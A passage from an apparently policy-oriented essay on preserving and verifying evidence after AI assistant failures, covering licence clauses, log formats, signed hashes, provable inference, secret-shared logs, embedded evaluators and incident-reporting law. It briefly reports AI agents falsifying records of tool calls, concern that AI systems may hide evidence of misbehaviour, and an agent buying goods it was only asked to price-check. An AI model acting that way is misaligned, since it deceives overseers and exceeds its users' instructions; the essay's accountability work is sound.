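The last objection is the cost of storage, which is small for text. If each of the three requests behind a refund contains 6,000 tokens, or about 24 kilobytes, a shop with 1,000 refund conversations a day would collect about 53 gigabytes in two years, which fits on a memory stick. Activations take far more space. A model with 100 layers that calculates 10,000 two-byte numbers per token in each layer would produce 12 gigabytes for a single request. No host could reasonably keep that for every customer, but an investigator can recalculate the activations from the saved text and weights.

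### What to put in the licence

The shop has the most influence before it signs. These six clauses would cover most of what it needed after the 340 refunds:

| Clause | What the shop would want | What standard terms usually offer |
|---|---|---|
| Log fields | A request identifier, exact model version, settings and time with every answer | An identifier and a model name, but not the full server configuration |
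| Retention | Prompts and outputs for 90 days | Often 30 days at most, or nothing |
| Model changes | 60 days' notice before a version retires, and notice of any change to the version in use | Published retirement dates; in 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice |
| Hold on deletion | The host stops deleting listed requests within one working day | The host may keep data longer for legal reasons, but the customer can't usually demand it |
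| Retired versions | The provider keeps the weights and configuration for two years and runs replays on request | In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but not to run them for customers |
| Contact and deadlines | A named engineer, a first answer in two working days and findings in 15 | A support queue, with faster service for customers who pay more |

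The hold on deletion would do little harm to privacy. The shop would list about 1,020 request identifiers, three for each refund, and the host would preserve only those requests. This works only if the shop saved the identifiers and noticed the problem before the deletion date. Under zero data retention the host has nothing to preserve, so the clause should also let the shop switch retention on at once, in case the failure happens again.

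Keeping a retired version doesn't expose the weights, because they stay with the provider. A provider's objection that a model is too dangerous to keep in working order would be weak if shops were using it last month, though a similar concern led OpenAI to encrypt its prototype after the Hugging Face attack.

A seventh clause could require both sides to treat a missing record as unfavourable to the company that promised to keep it. The EU's Product Liability Directive has a similar presumption against defendants who fail to disclose evidence. Without such a clause, a host that breaks its promise may lose nothing, since the shop can't prove what the missing prompt contained.

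A small shop is unlikely to get any of this by negotiating and will probably have to accept the standard terms. It can still choose a dated model version, where the provider offers one, instead of a name that always points to the newest version. It can also save the full text and identifiers itself, and keep a set of test refunds to run before each version change. A software firm that sells the same assistant to 500 shops has a better chance of negotiating, because the provider could lose all 500 at once.

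Public bodies can ask for more. The EU's model contract clauses for public buyers of AI require the supplier to build automatic logging into the system and allow the buyer to audit it. These clauses are voluntary, and they bind the company that sells the finished system. If that company rents its model from another company on standard terms, it may promise the public body records it has no right to obtain.

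### Logs in a common format

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs record what they do. Its conventions for generative AI give fixed names to fields such as the model requested, the model that produced the response, the response identifier and the tool called. If the shop and its suppliers all use these names, an investigator can join their logs without first working out what each company calls each field. Recording the requested model separately from the one that produced the response would also help identify the model used when the shop's own label is only "refund-bot".

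The conventions make the text of prompts and answers optional because it may be sensitive. A shop could therefore follow them fully and still lack the policy text that the model received. The shop also has only the host's report of which model answered.

A common format doesn't stop anyone from editing the log, and the AI agent itself might do so. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect monitoring tools as security-critical, because AI systems may begin to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Agents in the OpenAI incident had already falsified records of some tool calls.

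### Fingerprints and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing any character in the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. A host could hash each prompt and answer, add the model version and the time, and sign the result with a secret key. If the shop later produced the full prompt, the hash would show whether it was the text the host had received.

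This can avoid the conflict between privacy and evidence, because the host can delete the text and keep the hash. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes of every prompt and answer behind the 340 refunds would fill about 65 kilobytes. The host should add a random number to each text before hashing it. Otherwise, someone with the hash of a short message could identify the message by hashing likely guesses until one matched.

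Software developers already sign model files in this way, so a shop with open weights can check that its copy is the one the developer released. With a hosted model, the shop has no file to check. A signature then proves that the host made a statement about the version and that nobody has changed the statement since, but not that the statement was true.

Cryptography may eventually let customers verify which model produced an answer without having to trust the host. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that each answer came from it, without revealing the weights. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

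Making the proofs takes a lot of computing. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. The system needed about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. A proof for 1,024 tokens was almost 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check.

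No host is likely to accept that overhead for every customer message, but an investigation needs far fewer proofs. FlashProve handled about 110 tokens a second on one chip. At that speed, a provider could prove 149 replays of a 6,000-token refund request in a little over two hours, although longer texts and other models might be slower.

FlashProve still requires some trust. As Pogorelec notes, the team does not promise that its paper, its formally checked protocol and its working code all match. If a provider made the proof only after a complaint, the proof would show that the committed model gives that answer to that prompt, but not that the model was running on Saturday. A valid proof also doesn't show why the model approved the refund.

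### Logs that no one can open alone

The shop could encrypt its logs and divide the key among itself, the provider and an independent custodian, so that any two of them could open the logs together. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979, based on the fact that two points determine a straight line.

Suppose the key is 40. The shop picks a random slope, say 7, and calculates three points on the line *y* = 40 + 7*x*. It keeps the value at *x* = 1, which is 47, and gives the provider the value at *x* = 2, which is 54, and the custodian the value at *x* = 3, which is 61. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find the key at *x* = 0. A single share isn't enough, because every possible key has a line that passes through that point. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

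An investigator could then open the logs with help from the custodian and only one of the two companies. The contract would say when the custodian may help, for example after a serious injury or a court order. Encryption doesn't ensure that the logs are complete, because the shop could have left entries out before encrypting them. Any two keyholders could also open the logs secretly.

A custodian could also help with encrypted reasoning. Only Anthropic can currently decrypt the encrypted blocks in a customer's log. It would probably object to giving customers the text, since rivals could use it to train their own models. Having a custodian release the text only to an investigator would remove much of that objection.

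### Replays run by the provider

The provider can also keep the model and run inputs that the investigator supplies. In the coat refund case, the shop would send the saved prompt, and the provider would run it 149 times on the old version and return the answers. The weights would never leave the provider, and the customer's message would go to a company whose model had already processed it.

The investigator would have to trust the provider to use the right version and settings, and to report every run. As a precaution, the investigator could mix in old requests whose answers the shop already has, without saying which they are. If the provider had substituted a better-behaved model, its answers to those requests might differ. The investigator could also choose the random numbers that the model uses when picking tokens. Otherwise, a provider could run the request 500 times and send back 149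 good answers, each with a valid proof.

### Bringing the investigator to the evidence

These methods work for a prompt or a model version but not for training records, which an investigator may need to search without knowing what to look for. Reuel and colleagues list private access to datasets and outside access to models among the open technical problems of AI governance. For now, the investigator usually has to work inside the company, as the experts in the Toyota litigation did in their guarded room.

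The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises a framework for such investigations that METR published in July 2026. Investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether it might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for training runs that had reinforced the behaviour and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause.

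A search of the training data sounds harder to reconcile with trade secrets than the other kinds of access METR wants for this. But METR suggests using classifiers, which could count similar incidents without anyone outside the company reading all the data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests starting with a narrower one. This would also suit a licensed product, because a quick first look could identify records that a host was about to delete.

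In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access much like an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't make all its safety evidence public because some would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

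Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the best argument for this arrangement. Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests AI models itself, argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

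METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large assessment under the new access, shows how much of the secrecy problem remains. It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help competing developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that evidence had been redacted, and list the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

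Anthropic redacted nothing from the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but the reviewers had seen only a report that Anthropic wrote. Investigators with more access will find more that they can't publish, and readers will then have to trust the investigators' judgement.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doesn't think it is, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR itself discloses those ties and says that it shares a building with some AI companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants who audit a company would probably exclude METR.

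Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside evaluators have a valuable role, but warns that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so evaluators have to rely on judgement that outsiders can't inspect.

Her objection is weaker for investigations of past failures. Whether the coat's order date reached the model has a definite answer, which a second team can check from the same log. Gyges's objection applies to both. Anthropic, METR and any affected customer could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand that Anthropic can't end an investigation early, and by letting the customer help choose who carries it out.

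### Duties to keep and report evidence

All these arrangements depend on the provider's consent. GovAI would change the law instead. Its September 2026 brief, which responds mainly to incidents like the Hugging Face attack, recommends that legislators:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
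4. require more reliable ways to identify the agent responsible
5. specify which data the developers of the most advanced models must preserve
6. test safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
7. make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Identification would have helped Hugging Face, which recorded thousands of an agent's actions without knowing whose agent it was. The preservation rule would close the gap LaRoche found in the state laws. The main difficulty is privacy, but legislators could limit the risk by requiring a short retention period for everyone's records and a longer one for those connected to an incident.

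*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't. If the shop's payment system had blocked the 340 refunds, the assistant's mistakes would have been near misses. They would have provided the same evidence about the model, and the companies would have had less reason to fear a lawsuit. But language models make small mistakes constantly, so a duty to report every near miss would make the important ones hard to find. A reporting threshold needs an agreed definition of an incident, which did not exist in July 2025.

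Responding to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang (2026) find in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that standards are still missing. They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain because developers can't observe what happens to models that other people download and run. They also want reporting to cost less. A shop might report strange refunds on a one-page form, but not if it had to hire a lawyer to write the report.

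Ezell and colleagues suggest putting some facts in the incident report, while companies keep the more sensitive records and give them to investigators on request. This would help with confidentiality, since a public report on the refunds could name the model version and describe the error without including any customer's messages.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the US policy institute IAPS, proposes a safe harbour to address companies' fear of lawsuits. It would protect them from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. The paper also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

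A careless company could use this protection to escape responsibility for a failure by reporting it. A narrower protection would keep the report out of court but leave the original logs available to injured people, much as American courts may admit the NTSB's factual reports but not its conclusions. A company should also lose the protection if it leaves out something important that it knew. Cruise would have lost it because its first written reports omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. GovAI's suggestion of a trial run is sensible because nobody knows how much more companies would report under the protection.

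AI companies already share some information with each other. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers exploitable flaws, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement is limited to national security and public safety, so it would almost certainly not cover a tendency to approve late refunds. It is also unclear how the companies use it.

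A government database could be broader. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes a supporter who would make reports compulsory for incidents such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. The article mentions an AI agent that bought eggs when its user had asked it only to check prices. Reports of several such purchases might show that the same model was involved, if the form had a field for the model's version.

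### Should there be a permanent accident board?

Someone still has to investigate the reports that a database collects. By 2017 the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman was proposing a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB. The board could have permanent staff, secure rooms and the power to demand records from the provider, the deployer and the host at once. It could also admit all three as parties to an investigation, under the NTSB's rule that companies supply engineers and facts while the board writes the conclusions.

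The United States has tried something similar for hacking. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, had no power to compel companies to produce evidence. In 2024 it reported on a 2023 break-in in which hackers linked to China read US officials' email on Microsoft's servers. Detailed logs that the State Department paid extra for helped it discover the intrusion. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial key, and corrected it after the board's questions. Neither Microsoft nor the board could establish how the hackers obtained the key. In January 2025 the government dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another set of hacks.

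The board got Microsoft to correct its account, which a customer acting alone might not have managed. But the board couldn't recover evidence that Microsoft didn't have, and it lasted only as long as the government wanted it.

There are serious arguments against an AI board. It would gather several companies' secrets in one place, where a single break-in could expose them all. It would compete for staff with companies that pay far more, and many of its experts would come from those companies. Regulators such as the EU's AI Office already have some of the same powers, and a company might delay telling one authority while it negotiated with another. A national board would have little power over a foreign provider without an international agreement like Annex 13.

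Another objection is that investigations are too slow. The NTSB took nearly two years to report on the Boeing 787 battery, and by then an AI company might have replaced the failed model several times. The delay matters less if someone has preserved the model, since its weights do not degrade. A company can also issue a safe procedure long before investigators finish, as Airbus did within days of the Qantas accident. The board's most urgent power would therefore be to order every company involved, on the day it hears of a failure, to stop deleting records.

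A board would probably take only a few of the most serious cases each year. The ambulance case might qualify, but the refund case would not. The shop would therefore still depend on its own logs and any evidence its licence allowed it to request.
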